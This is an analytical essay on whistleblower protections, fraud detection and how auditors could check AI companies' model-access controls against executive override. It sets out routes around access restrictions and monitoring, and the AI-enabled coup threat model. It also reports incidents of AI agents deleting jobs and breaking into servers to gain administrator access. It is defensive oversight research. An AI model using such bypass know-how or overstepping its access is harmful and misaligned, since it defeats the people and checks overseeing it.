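An employee who reports an executive may lose their job, so the law offers compensation for retaliation and the prospect of a reward. *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, a page from OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, describes the main protection for employees of public companies. An employer may not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass an employee for reporting conduct that the employee reasonably believes violates SEC rules or certain fraud laws. The protection covers reports to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to investigate.

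An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor. If there is no final decision within 180 days of the complaint, and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith, they can take the case to a federal court. A successful employee can get their job back, along with lost pay, interest and legal costs. Employers cannot require staff to waive these rights or to settle such disputes through arbitration. But the employee may spend months without a salary first, and the authorities must notify the employer and the person named in the complaint. The employee must also show that what they reported relates to one of the violations listed in the law.

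The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards for whistleblowers, defined for this purpose in the U.S. Code as people who give the SEC information about a violation of securities law. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, a whistleblower who voluntarily provides original information that leads to a successful case receives between 10% and 30% of the money that the authorities collect. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody may act to stop a person from contacting the agency.

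Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only if they qualified as SEC whistleblowers before it happened, according to the law firm Cooley's *SEC Whistleblower Incentives and Protections*. If an employee tells only their supervisor and loses their job the next day, Sarbanes-Oxley may protect them, but Dodd-Frank will not. Cautious employees therefore have a reason to contact the SEC before, or as well as, using the company's hotline.

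Even large rewards may not outweigh the risk of reporting fraud. Suppose an employee thinks reporting carries a 50% chance of losing $400,000 in future earnings, an expected cost of $200,000. If the SEC would collect $10 million from a successful case, the reward would be $1 million to $3 million. With a 5% chance of success, the expected reward is only $50,000 to $150,000. At 20%, it is $200,000 to $600,000, which at least covers the expected cost. Some people will report for moral reasons regardless, but the financial incentive depends on the SEC bringing cases and collecting money.

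The SEC made more than twice as many whistleblower awards in the year to September 2026 as in the year before, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). But it brought 22% fewer enforcement actions, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 348 actions and about $1.1 billion in monetary relief. Awards follow successful cases, so the 2026 awards may reflect earlier enforcement. If enforcement keeps declining, future whistleblowers may have less reason to expect a reward.

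### Whether rewards and independence increase detection

In a well-known study, Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds that came to light from outside management and the board, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies often bill the government, and the False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of the money recovered. They saw this as evidence that financial incentives encourage employees to expose fraud.

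The difference is large, but it rests on few cases, since the percentages imply about 7 of 17 in healthcare and 19 of 135 elsewhere. Healthcare employees may also find fraud easier to spot, for example when their employer bills for treatment that nobody provided. The frauds predate the SEC's reward programme, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it works. Employees might want compensation because reporting fraud can harm their careers. In 82% of the same study's cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said they had been fired, had quit under duress, or had seen their responsibilities change significantly.

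The evidence for independent boards is weaker. Beasley and colleagues compared companies that the SEC had accused of fraud with similar companies that it had not. They found no meaningful differences in many common characteristics of the boards and audit committees, including their size, composition, experience and how often they met.

Independence may still be useful despite this result. By the end of the period, regulation had made boards more alike, which left less variation to study. Some of the comparison companies may also have been committing undetected fraud. If a good committee helps to expose a fraud, its company is more likely to appear among the known cases, which could hide the committee's benefit. Letting independent directors choose the auditor may also have contributed to the rise in auditors' share of discoveries after 2002.

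The comparison supports the objection that formal independence may not make directors willing to challenge a chief executive. A director with no financial ties to the company can still lack the time, knowledge or confidence to reject a plausible explanation. A director who is an old friend of the chief executive might be braver, but would also have more reason to overlook problems. Independence removes some of the penalties for asking a difficult question, but the director still has to ask it and insist on evidence that did not come from the executive.

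## What override by leadership would mean for access to AI models

Executives at an AI company can falsify accounts like executives anywhere else, but they also control models that could do great harm if misused. The leading companies limit who may use, copy, alter or run their most capable models, and who may run them without safeguards. These model-access restrictions are internal controls, and a determined executive might override them much as WorldCom's executives overrode the controls on capital spending.

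### What AI companies restrict

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without the company's safeguards or monitoring, and the company may never get the copy back. In October 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published non-binding plans to require several people to authorise access to weights and to make that access temporary (Anthropic, 2026).

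Companies also restrict models they have not released. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public (SiliconANGLE, *AI constraints must come before deployment, not after*, 2026). In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of security flaws, including critical ones in every major operating system and web browser. An employee with access to such a model could find flaws that the software's users don't know about.

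Some versions of a model lack the usual safeguards. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add classifiers, which are separate programs that block harmful questions and answers. Researchers sometimes need a version without these protections, for example to measure how much the model could help a hacker. Anthropic says that running models without their cyber safeguards is standard in cybersecurity evaluations.

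Computing power matters because it determines how many copies of a model a person can run and whether they can train a new version. Companies also need to restrict who can control the monitoring of internal use, since someone who can switch it off can use the other assets without leaving a record. Privileged access (the right to change permissions, settings or logs) can therefore be as dangerous as access to a model.

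### The argument that leaders could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the most detailed case for restricting leaders. It argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. Today, anyone who tries this needs soldiers, officials and other staff, many of whom might refuse. AI that surpassed the best human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design could replace much of their help. The paper estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain.

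They expect access to such systems to become concentrated as models grow more dangerous, with companies withholding them from the public and then from most employees. But a chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access, perhaps arguing that it would raise productivity or reduce legal liability. If AI also took over the work of AI researchers, fewer employees would be able to notice. A leader with this access could get help that nobody else had, or secretly train the next generation of models to be loyal to them.

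On this argument, a restriction that binds everyone except the chief executive may be worse than a looser one that leaves hundreds of people with access, because it gives one person exclusive use of the model. Davidson and colleagues therefore want security that holds against even the most senior insiders. They suggest requiring several people's permission to use models without safeguards, logging that use, and dividing model development between teams.

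*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, examines internal deployment, in which a company makes an AI system available only within its own organisation. The most advanced systems will be used this way first, and may never be made available outside the company. Stix and colleagues worry that AI systems could covertly pursue goals of their own, and that a company automating its research could gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before outsiders noticed. They recommend tiers of access based on need, a team to monitor internal use and a board to oversee it. They also acknowledge that outsiders know very little about internal deployment, and that no public evidence showed whether or not companies were applying these systems with minimal scrutiny.

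Some executives accept part of this argument. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. He cited their control of data centres and frontier models.

### Objections to the argument

Coups are very rare in established democracies, largely because soldiers stay loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to do the same. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson agreed that these countries resist military coups well, but said that elected leaders have still dismantled checks on their own power, as in Venezuela, and that AI systems might not share soldiers' scruples. He also thinks a coup could succeed if only about 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the coup's leader, as long as the rest did nothing.

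This reply works better for a head of state than for the head of an AI company, who has no authority over the armed forces. A chief executive who wanted to use force would have to hack military systems, plant secret loyalties in them or build weapons unnoticed. Davidson and colleagues concede that all their main risk factors depend on AI far more advanced than the systems of April 2025. Models have become much better at finding security flaws since then, but the scenarios involving force also require machines that can replace soldiers.

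Competition might prevent a takeover too. If five companies have similar models, the leader of one gains no decisive advantage by using its model in secret. Davidson and colleagues agree that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous, although they think a serious risk would remain with several projects.

The researchers admit that a leader who wanted power could first remove many of the safeguards they propose. But they expect some would-be usurpers to act only if an easy opportunity arises, and other powerful people may resist the removal of a safeguard they depend on. Somebody might also see the safeguard being removed, so an auditor can look for signs of it.

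The takeover argument is a forecast about technology that does not fully exist, and researchers cannot yet test it against cases as they have tested claims about accounting fraud. But the case for restricting executives does not depend on it. An executive with unmonitored access to a model that finds security flaws could break into a rival's network or a journalist's phone, which is a much smaller crime than a coup but requires far less capable technology.

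### Routes around an access restriction

The main ways of overriding an accounting control have close counterparts in access to models:

| Route | Example from accounting | Counterpart at an AI company | What a test of the control might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order | A finance chief has staff post and approve a false entry | An executive tells an administrator to grant access | The right person granted access |
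| An exemption | Payments below a set amount need no second approval | Someone places an account or project outside the rule | The rule worked wherever it applied |
| A policy change | Managers change how they estimate a cost, without good reason | An executive relaxes the rule before using the model | All use complied with the current rule |
| Weakened records | Staff alter a report before the auditor sees it | Someone reduces logging or deletes records | The remaining records show no violation |
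| A missing system | False entries bypass the spending-approval process | A copy of the model runs on a system missing from the inventory | Every listed system passed |

An exemption can be especially easy to hide in software. At the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, hidden code exempted its sister firm, Alameda Research, from limits that applied to other customers.

Two incidents at Anthropic show how such gaps can arise without anyone intending them. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, according to *Anthropic's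 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis of the company's report by the security blog ai.rud.is. An auditor who tested the classifiers only on the public product could have found them working. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

In the other incident, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by automated monitoring gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted many jobs. The company noticed the deletions but not the unmonitored agents, so perhaps nobody would have found out if that agent had only read files. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake while trying to delete its own jobs, but ai.rud.is notes that this cannot be confirmed without a monitoring record.

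Both incidents appear to have been accidents. An executive who knew about a similar gap could use it without giving an order or changing a setting.

### How model access differs from accounts

Every accounting entry has two sides, and auditors can eventually compare a company's books with its bank balance. WorldCom's executives could hide costs only by recording false assets, which stayed in the ledger for someone to find. Model use doesn't create matching records by default. If an executive runs a model for an hour and the system keeps no log, auditors have no discrepancy to find.

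Companies can create records of model use that are closer to a financial ledger. Anthropic's *Previous goals* reports that by October 2026 the company had begun attaching digital signatures to all its internal model output and was building a prototype to check that output comes from a particular set of weights. These measures could help reveal a secretly altered model. But a valid signature does not show that the person using the model had permission, and a copy running outside the company's systems would produce no signed output to check.

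Timing also matters more for model access than for accounting. Accounting frauds often last for years, so an annual audit has a chance to catch them before they grow, and the company can correct its published figures. An executive could copy a model's weights in February, ten months before a year-end review, and no correction would recover the copy. More frequent reports can also leave long gaps. Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering events up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. If someone broke a rule the day after that date, up to about seven months could pass before the next report.

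Model access also has no obvious equivalent of a material sum. At an AI company, one session among millions might matter, and a random sample would almost certainly miss it. A reviewer who did see the session might not recognise it as misuse, since employees who defend a network and those who attack one both begin by looking for flaws. Davidson and colleagues point out that some misuse becomes apparent only across many sessions.

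A leader might need only one session with a model to break into a network, but designing weapons or training a secretly loyal model would probably take a lot of computing power over weeks or months. The most ambitious abuses may therefore leave more evidence than small ones, unless the leader also controls the records of computing use.

### Whether a policy change counts as a bypass

WorldCom's executives could not lawfully rewrite the accounting rules that made line costs an expense, because those rules came from outside the company. AI companies write many of their own access rules. Suppose a company requires two people to approve any use of a model without safeguards. On Monday the chief executive deletes the requirement, on Tuesday they use the model without safeguards or anyone else's approval, and on Wednesday they restore the requirement. An auditor who compared Tuesday's session with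 Tuesday's policy would find no violation.

The company and its auditor need to decide in advance whether that counts as a bypass. COSO's distinction between override and intervention turns on whether the purpose is legitimate, which an auditor cannot observe. A more practical test would treat a policy change as a bypass unless three conditions hold:

- The body with authority over the policy approved the change before anyone relied on it.
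- The company recorded the change and the reason for it.
- Someone independent of the people who benefit learned of it in time to object.

The chief executive's change on Monday fails this test. A board's open vote to relax the rule would pass, even if the new rule was unwise. The test is still open to abuse, because a compliant board might approve anything. An auditor could reduce this problem by reporting every change during the period, including valid ones, so readers could judge them.

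Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has a procedure for changing the policy that would satisfy much of this test. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. But this procedure covers only changes to the policy, and many access rules may exist only as internal instructions or system settings.

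A company can also weaken a restriction openly. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats that its main security standard had to address. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version included a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the company can change the contents at any time, so the policy ultimately rests on trust.

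A company can also leave a rule unchanged and decide that it does not apply. xAI had a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, reasoning that the threshold did not cover a model designed for coding, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. That rule covered model releases, but an executive could interpret an access rule just as narrowly.

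Leaders have less freedom to make exceptions when the rule comes from outside the company. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models by all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the company suspended access for all customers to avoid difficulties in complying. Anthropic's executives could not lawfully exempt a foreign colleague by editing company policy, so a secret exemption would clearly have been a violation.

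### Four claims about access restrictions

A company that says it restricts access to its models could mean any of four things, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. The restrictions exist.
2. They operated over a stated period.
3. Every exception was recorded and reported to someone independent.
4. Leaders cannot bypass them.

Suppose a company has a written rule that two people must approve access to its weights, and its systems enforce the rule. That supports the first claim. If employees requested access 300 times last year and every request in a sample had two genuine approvals, that is evidence for the second.

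The third claim is much stronger because it depends on completeness. A log of 12 exceptions, all reported to the board, supports it only if nobody could have made a thirteenth without creating a record. The person who receives the reports must also be independent of the people who use the exceptions, so a report to the chief executive about the chief executive's own access would not count.

The fourth claim is about what leaders could do. A company might have a complete log and no improper exceptions only because its leaders never wanted any. The claim would still be false if the chief executive could order two administrators to approve a request, or replace an administrator who refused. Its meaning also depends on who might help, since a system that stops an executive acting alone may not stop one working with three engineers.

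### What companies have published about their own leaders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective from July 2026, addresses misuse by chief executives. It recommends that if a developer's AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, the developer should show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls or monitoring to stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round rules on internal use. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it unilaterally.

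Anthropic's own plan concentrates on records. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, the company aims to have centralised records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders. It thinks its models could plausibly reach the capability level in the recommendation as soon as early 2027, so there may be little time to find out whether the records work. The company says its roadmap goals may change.

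Anthropic's August 2026 report lists two-party approval for access to weights among ten controls, but ai.rud.is notes that sophisticated insiders are outside the scope of the company's protections. Under Anthropic's 2025 definition, these are employees who have access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An executive who could request such access would belong to this excluded group. Anthropic also redacted caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how far to rely on the two-party rule.

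In August, monitoring also did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters, and there were simple ways to disable it. Anthropic withheld the details of these weaknesses from the public report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later expansion of monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. The company was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. An executive who disabled those protections on purpose would be harder to stop.

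Anthropic can therefore make the first of the four claims, and it has disclosed controls and failures relevant to the second. It is still building the records it would need to support the third, and it treats the fourth as a goal for the industry.

OpenAI has shown that it can withdraw access from its own staff. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company halted internal use of an unreleased model after failures during a limited rollout, rebuilt parts of its monitoring, and then restored access with restrictions. OpenAI was responding to the model's behaviour, so the episode is not evidence that its restrictions would hold if an executive tried to override them.

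Outside reviewers have some access, but little of it concerns leaders. Anthropic has promised that a third party will review about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good. The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an external review of a Risk Report, but as of thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report. After Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, the company gave the evaluation organisation METR wide access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. That investigation concerned specific incidents involving models, but an inquiry into an executive's use of a model would need similar access.

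Anthropic's employees can report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive. The board receives quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, but an update that management prepares is weaker protection than a complaint that goes straight to a director.

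## Adapting audit procedures to model access

An outside auditor could check an AI company's access restrictions with much the same methods that auditors use to look for management override in accounts. The standards behind those methods, ISA 240 and AS 2401, cover financial statements, so applying them to AI models is mostly extrapolation. Parts of the approach do have published support. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside auditors need non-public information such as governance records, staff interviews and data on how a company allocates its computing power. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists access controls, logging, weight protection and override controls among the things a company's own auditors could review.

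| Procedure for accounts | Counterpart for model access | Where the parallel comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Testing journal entries | Testing privileged-access events, permission changes and logging changes | The IAASB's warning signs include entries by administrators and switched-off logs; the rest is extrapolation |
| Evaluating unusual transactions | Reviewing exceptions and emergency access | Extrapolation from COSO's distinction between override and intervention |
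| Reviewing past estimates | Comparing the stated reason for access with the use made of it | Extrapolation |
| Checking the ledger against outside evidence | Reconciling computing hours with approved work | Brundage and colleagues recommend access to the data; the reconciliation is extrapolation |

### Privileged-access events

An auditor of model access would search for suspicious changes to what people can do with a model, much as a financial auditor does for changes to the ledger. The relevant events include grants of access to the weights, changes to permissions or logging, and sessions in which someone ran a model without its safeguards.

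The auditor first needs a complete list of access changes. One test of completeness is whether the recorded changes explain the current permissions. Suppose 180 accounts could read the weights on 1 January, and the log shows 95 grants and 70 removals during the year. There should now be 205 accounts with access. If the system shows 207, two accounts gained access without a recorded grant. Like the equivalent check on journal entries, this test does not detect missing records if somebody deleted both a grant and the later removal.

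The auditor also has to connect each event to a person, which is harder when staff share accounts or delegate work to AI agents. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. An auditor who found such an event in a log would have to work out who started the agent and what that person told it to do.

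A company may refuse to hand over a complete record. According to the same complaint, OpenAI would not give the state detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are allegations, and a company may have legal grounds for withholding documents from a government that is investigating it. An auditor has no subpoena power, so if a company withholds records, the auditor can only report the gap or decline to give an opinion.

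Suppose an invented company gives its auditor a complete list of 40,000 privileged-access events for the year. The auditor decides to examine every event in three categories:

| Category | Events |
|---|---|
| Changes to logging | 60 |
| Access requested by or for an executive | 110 |
| Access granted and removed within 24 hours | 190 |
| Less events in two categories | −20 |
| Total to examine | 340 |

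Reviewing the 340 events at half an hour each takes one person about a month. The auditor finds good explanations for 331 of them. Another five were routine maintenance that nobody had documented. The remaining four happened on one night in March. At 23:10 an administrator switched off logging on a cluster of 1,000 AI chips and gave a shared account access to the weights. At 01:40 the administrator removed the access and switched logging back on. The administrator tells the auditor that the chief technology officer had phoned to ask for an urgent test.

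The auditor now knows that someone could have used the weights unobserved for two and a half hours, but cannot tell from the events what anyone did with them.

An executive who knew the criteria could have left the logging alone, asked a researcher to make the request, and kept the access for 25 hours. The events would then be among the 39,660 that the auditor did not select. If the auditor also examined 100 of those at random, each would have about a 0.25% chance of being included. An executive could also use a researcher's existing account, which would require no new permission and so create no event of this kind.

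Auditors can make their work less predictable by planting events. With the board's permission, an auditor could arrange an unexplained grant of access to an executive's account and see whether anyone questions it. This would be a harder test than replaying a known incident. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. That result is useful, but the company already knew what the breach looked like.

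### Exceptions and emergency access

Many companies have emergency accounts that let an engineer skip the usual approval during an outage. As with an unusual transaction, the auditor has to ask why the account was used even if the paperwork is in order. The auditor would need a reason written at the time, the name of the person who approved the access, the time it ended, and evidence from another source that the emergency was real.

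Suppose staff used emergency accounts 14 times during the year and cited an outage every time. Customer complaints confirm 11 of the outages. The other three may have been internal failures that customers never noticed, so the auditor checks the engineering records for those nights. If the records show no failures and the same executive requested access each time, the auditor has good reason to suspect override.

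This review could miss an executive who waited for a real outage and used it as cover, or exceptions that nobody thought of as exceptions. In October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about its safety practices. As Constantin reports, their letter cited a *New York Times* account in which two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

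If that account is right, the executives knowingly left a gap in the monitoring, but a log of emergency access would not have recorded their decision. An auditor would be more likely to learn of it from internal messages or the two employees.

### Stated reasons and actual use

Auditors could check requests for access against what happened later, as they do with accounting estimates. Suppose a researcher asks for two weeks of access to a version of a model without safeguards, to measure how well it finds flaws in 50 test programs. A month later, the auditor checks whether the sessions involved those programs, whether the researcher wrote up any results, and whether the access ended on time.

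Patterns across many requests may reveal more than any single request. If an executive gave "safety evaluation" as the reason for 20 requests and only four led to an evaluation, the other 16 need explaining, because researchers rarely abandon four out of five projects.

This kind of review can also catch access that is no longer needed. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter she wrote with her colleagues Korbak and Balesni after OpenAI dismissed all three, says that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. On this account, a routine comparison of permissions with current needs would have found the unneeded access before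 she opened the email.

The auditor needs a record of what the model did and reasons more specific than "research", which would cover almost anything. The record may contain trade secrets or dangerous information, so Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly.

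Even full transcripts may not show whether someone was looking for flaws in order to fix them or to exploit them.

### Reconciling computing hours

The auditor of the invented company still has to find out what happened on that night in March. The company's own logs are blank for those hours, but a separate meter records how long each chip was in use. The auditor takes the 1,000 hours around the incident, or about six weeks, and tries to match all the computing on the cluster to approved projects:

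| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Metered use | 1,000,000 |
| Use traced to approved work | 996,500 |
| Unexplained | 3,500 |

The gap is only 0.35% of the total, and much of it could have harmless causes. Jobs crash before the system records them, engineers test hardware, and two clocks may record different end times for the same job. If the meter is accurate only to within 0.5%, its reading could be off by 5,000 hours, which is more than the whole gap.

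The auditor can learn more from when the unexplained chip-hours occurred than from their total. Suppose 1,000 of them are scattered across the six weeks, and the other 2,500 fall between 23:10 and 01:40 on the night in question. All 1,000 chips were therefore running while the logging was off. If one copy of the model needs eight chips, that was enough to run 125 copies at once. This doesn't prove misuse, because legitimate jobs running that night would have gone unrecorded too. To check for such jobs, the auditor could question the researchers who had jobs running just before and after the gap, and look for the results of the "urgent test".

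Training a leading model from scratch takes millions of chip-hours, so nobody could have hidden that in a gap of 3,500. But the gap is large enough for someone to have modified an existing model, for example by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests, or to have used one to search for security flaws.

The limit does not apply to copying the weights, which uses almost no chip time. Someone could copy a one-terabyte file in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The limit also does not apply to misuse inside approved projects. If 1% of the traced hours had false descriptions, they would total 9,965 hours, nearly three times the unexplained amount. The reconciliation therefore works best alongside the review of what people did with their access.

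All of this depends on leaders having no control over the meter. If the technology chief could change the metered total to 996,500, the gap would disappear. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider could send usage records straight to the auditor. If it has its own data centres, the auditor could compare the reported use with the electricity company's readings. Those readings are much less precise, so they would probably reveal a large hidden training run but not a few thousand chip-hours.

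The meter also has to cover every chip. An auditor could check this by comparing the company's chip purchases with its cluster inventory, using invoices and payments that the financial auditor may already have examined. If the company bought 12,000 chips and the inventory lists 11,600, the auditor should ask where the other 400 are. This comparison would miss computing power that an executive had rented privately to run a copied model.

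### Controls that leave better evidence

Companies can design access controls so that an override is harder to carry out and leaves more for an auditor to find.

#### Approval by two people with separate reporting lines

If both approvers work for the technology chief, a single order can get both approvals. If one instead works for the head of research and the other for a security chief whom only the board can dismiss, the technology chief has to persuade someone they have no authority over. That person can refuse and tell the board.

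Besides the approvals, the auditor may be able to examine refused requests, changes to the list of approvers, and cases where an approver moved to another job soon after refusing a request. At WorldCom, executives who met a refusal found someone else to make the accounting entry, so a record of refusals would have shown auditors where to look.

Both approvers may still obey an order from the chief executive. In most companies everyone ultimately reports to the chief executive, so having the approvers report to different managers does little to restrain that person. An approver who answers to the board is better protected, but may still defer to a founder who controls the board or who seems to have a good reason. The auditor can check who has the power to dismiss each approver, but cannot be sure how either would respond to a direct order.

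#### Tamper-evident logs with an outside holder

A tamper-evident log usually relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character of the data produces a completely different fingerprint. Each entry in the log includes a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint *n* = H(record *n*, fingerprint *n* − 1)

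If someone deletes the 500th of 40,000 records, every fingerprint from that point on will be wrong. An administrator could recalculate all of them, so the company needs to send copies of the fingerprints to an outside holder. If the holder receives the latest fingerprint every five minutes, anyone who rewrites earlier records will produce fingerprints that do not match the holder's copies.

The holder needs only the fingerprints to detect a change, so the company can keep the records confidential. But while the auditor could tell from the fingerprints that someone had tampered with the log, they could not use them to recover a deleted record. Sending the holder encrypted copies of the full records would solve this, provided company leaders could not withhold the key.

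The method protects only the events that reach the log. In the invented example, it would preserve the record that the administrator switched off logging, but the log would have no record of the next two and a half hours. A system that was never connected to the log would leave no trace in it. The calculation also cannot distinguish a true record from a false one, so an entry that gives "urgent test" as the reason for access will pass every check even if that reason is false.

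#### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation lets a chip prove what software it is running. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider who knows the approved software's fingerprint can check the signature and compare the two fingerprints. If the approved software includes the monitoring system, an administrator could not turn it off without changing or stopping the chip's reports.

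This would address a weakness of ordinary logs, which depend on the company's software to record events accurately. It could also help with the inventory, since each chip has its own key and the auditor could request a report from every purchased chip.

The technology is not yet mature enough to support strong claims about a large AI company. The checks would have to cover thousands of chips working together and software that changes constantly, and withstand insiders with physical access to the machines. Brundage and colleagues think audits that could rule out significant deception by a company are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and they call for research and early trials. Attestation also does not show what a model is being used for, so a chief executive could misuse a model on a chip running exactly the approved software.

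### Internal auditors at AI companies

An outside auditor who visits once a year would not have learned what happened on the night in March until months later. Internal auditors could have investigated the next morning if they had access to the records and did not report to the technology chief.

Gomez and colleagues propose that AI companies set up internal audit departments that report directly to the board. Auditors would examine three levels: the models, including their dangerous capabilities; the systems around them, such as access controls and logs; and governance, including board oversight and override controls. Existing skills in auditing IT and security would transfer well to the systems level. The evidence would include policies, organisation charts, staff interviews, incident records, logs and code.

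An audit team could benefit from combining a permanent head of audit inside the company with specialists from outside. The head of audit could see the most sensitive material and decide which parts to share with the specialists, whose independence would make the findings more credible. Auditors who can see more give better assurance but also create more risk of a leak. An internal auditor who could read every log and inspect the weights would need as much supervision as the people under audit.

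The paper compares options but does not test them at an AI company. It rates findings about governance as the slowest to go out of date, because reporting lines and the authority to escalate a problem seldom change. That seems right for reporting lines, but an executive can override a control overnight without changing them. Reviews of governance would therefore need to be paired with continuous checks on permissions and logging. The paper also cites earlier work in which Schuett warned that it would be hard to keep internal auditors independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

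### Interviews and legal protection for staff

The administrator in the example told the auditor that the order came from the technology chief. This was the most useful fact in the investigation, and no log contained it. An auditor could ask everyone who administers access whether anyone has asked them to grant it outside the normal process, whether they have ever refused such a request and what happened next, and what they would do if the chief executive phoned one evening with one.

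The auditor should choose whom to interview, include people who have recently left the company, and speak to them all without a manager present. Some may still stay quiet because they fear or trust an executive, as happened at WorldCom.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has given some of these employees legal protection since January 2026. A developer of the most advanced models may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern. Each quarter, they must share the reports with officers and directors, but not share a report with an officer or director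 accused of wrongdoing in it.

SB 53 has two gaps that matter for audits of model access. First, it covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include the administrator who received the phone call. Second, it protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but it does not list private auditors. Other employment laws may protect an employee who talks to an auditor, but SB 53 does not clearly do so.

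The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and lets them go to a public authority without reporting internally first. If a whistleblower sues over retaliation, the employer has to prove that it acted for some other reason. But the directive works through the laws of the member states, so it mostly helps people who work in Europe. It also protects only certain reporting routes, and telling a private auditor counts only if the company has appointed that auditor to run its reporting channel. An executive's secret use of a model might also break the company's rules without breaching the AI Act.

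### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. The case is some of the best public evidence on how freely an AI company's employees can speak to outside evaluators, but the two sides disagree about why the researchers were dismissed.

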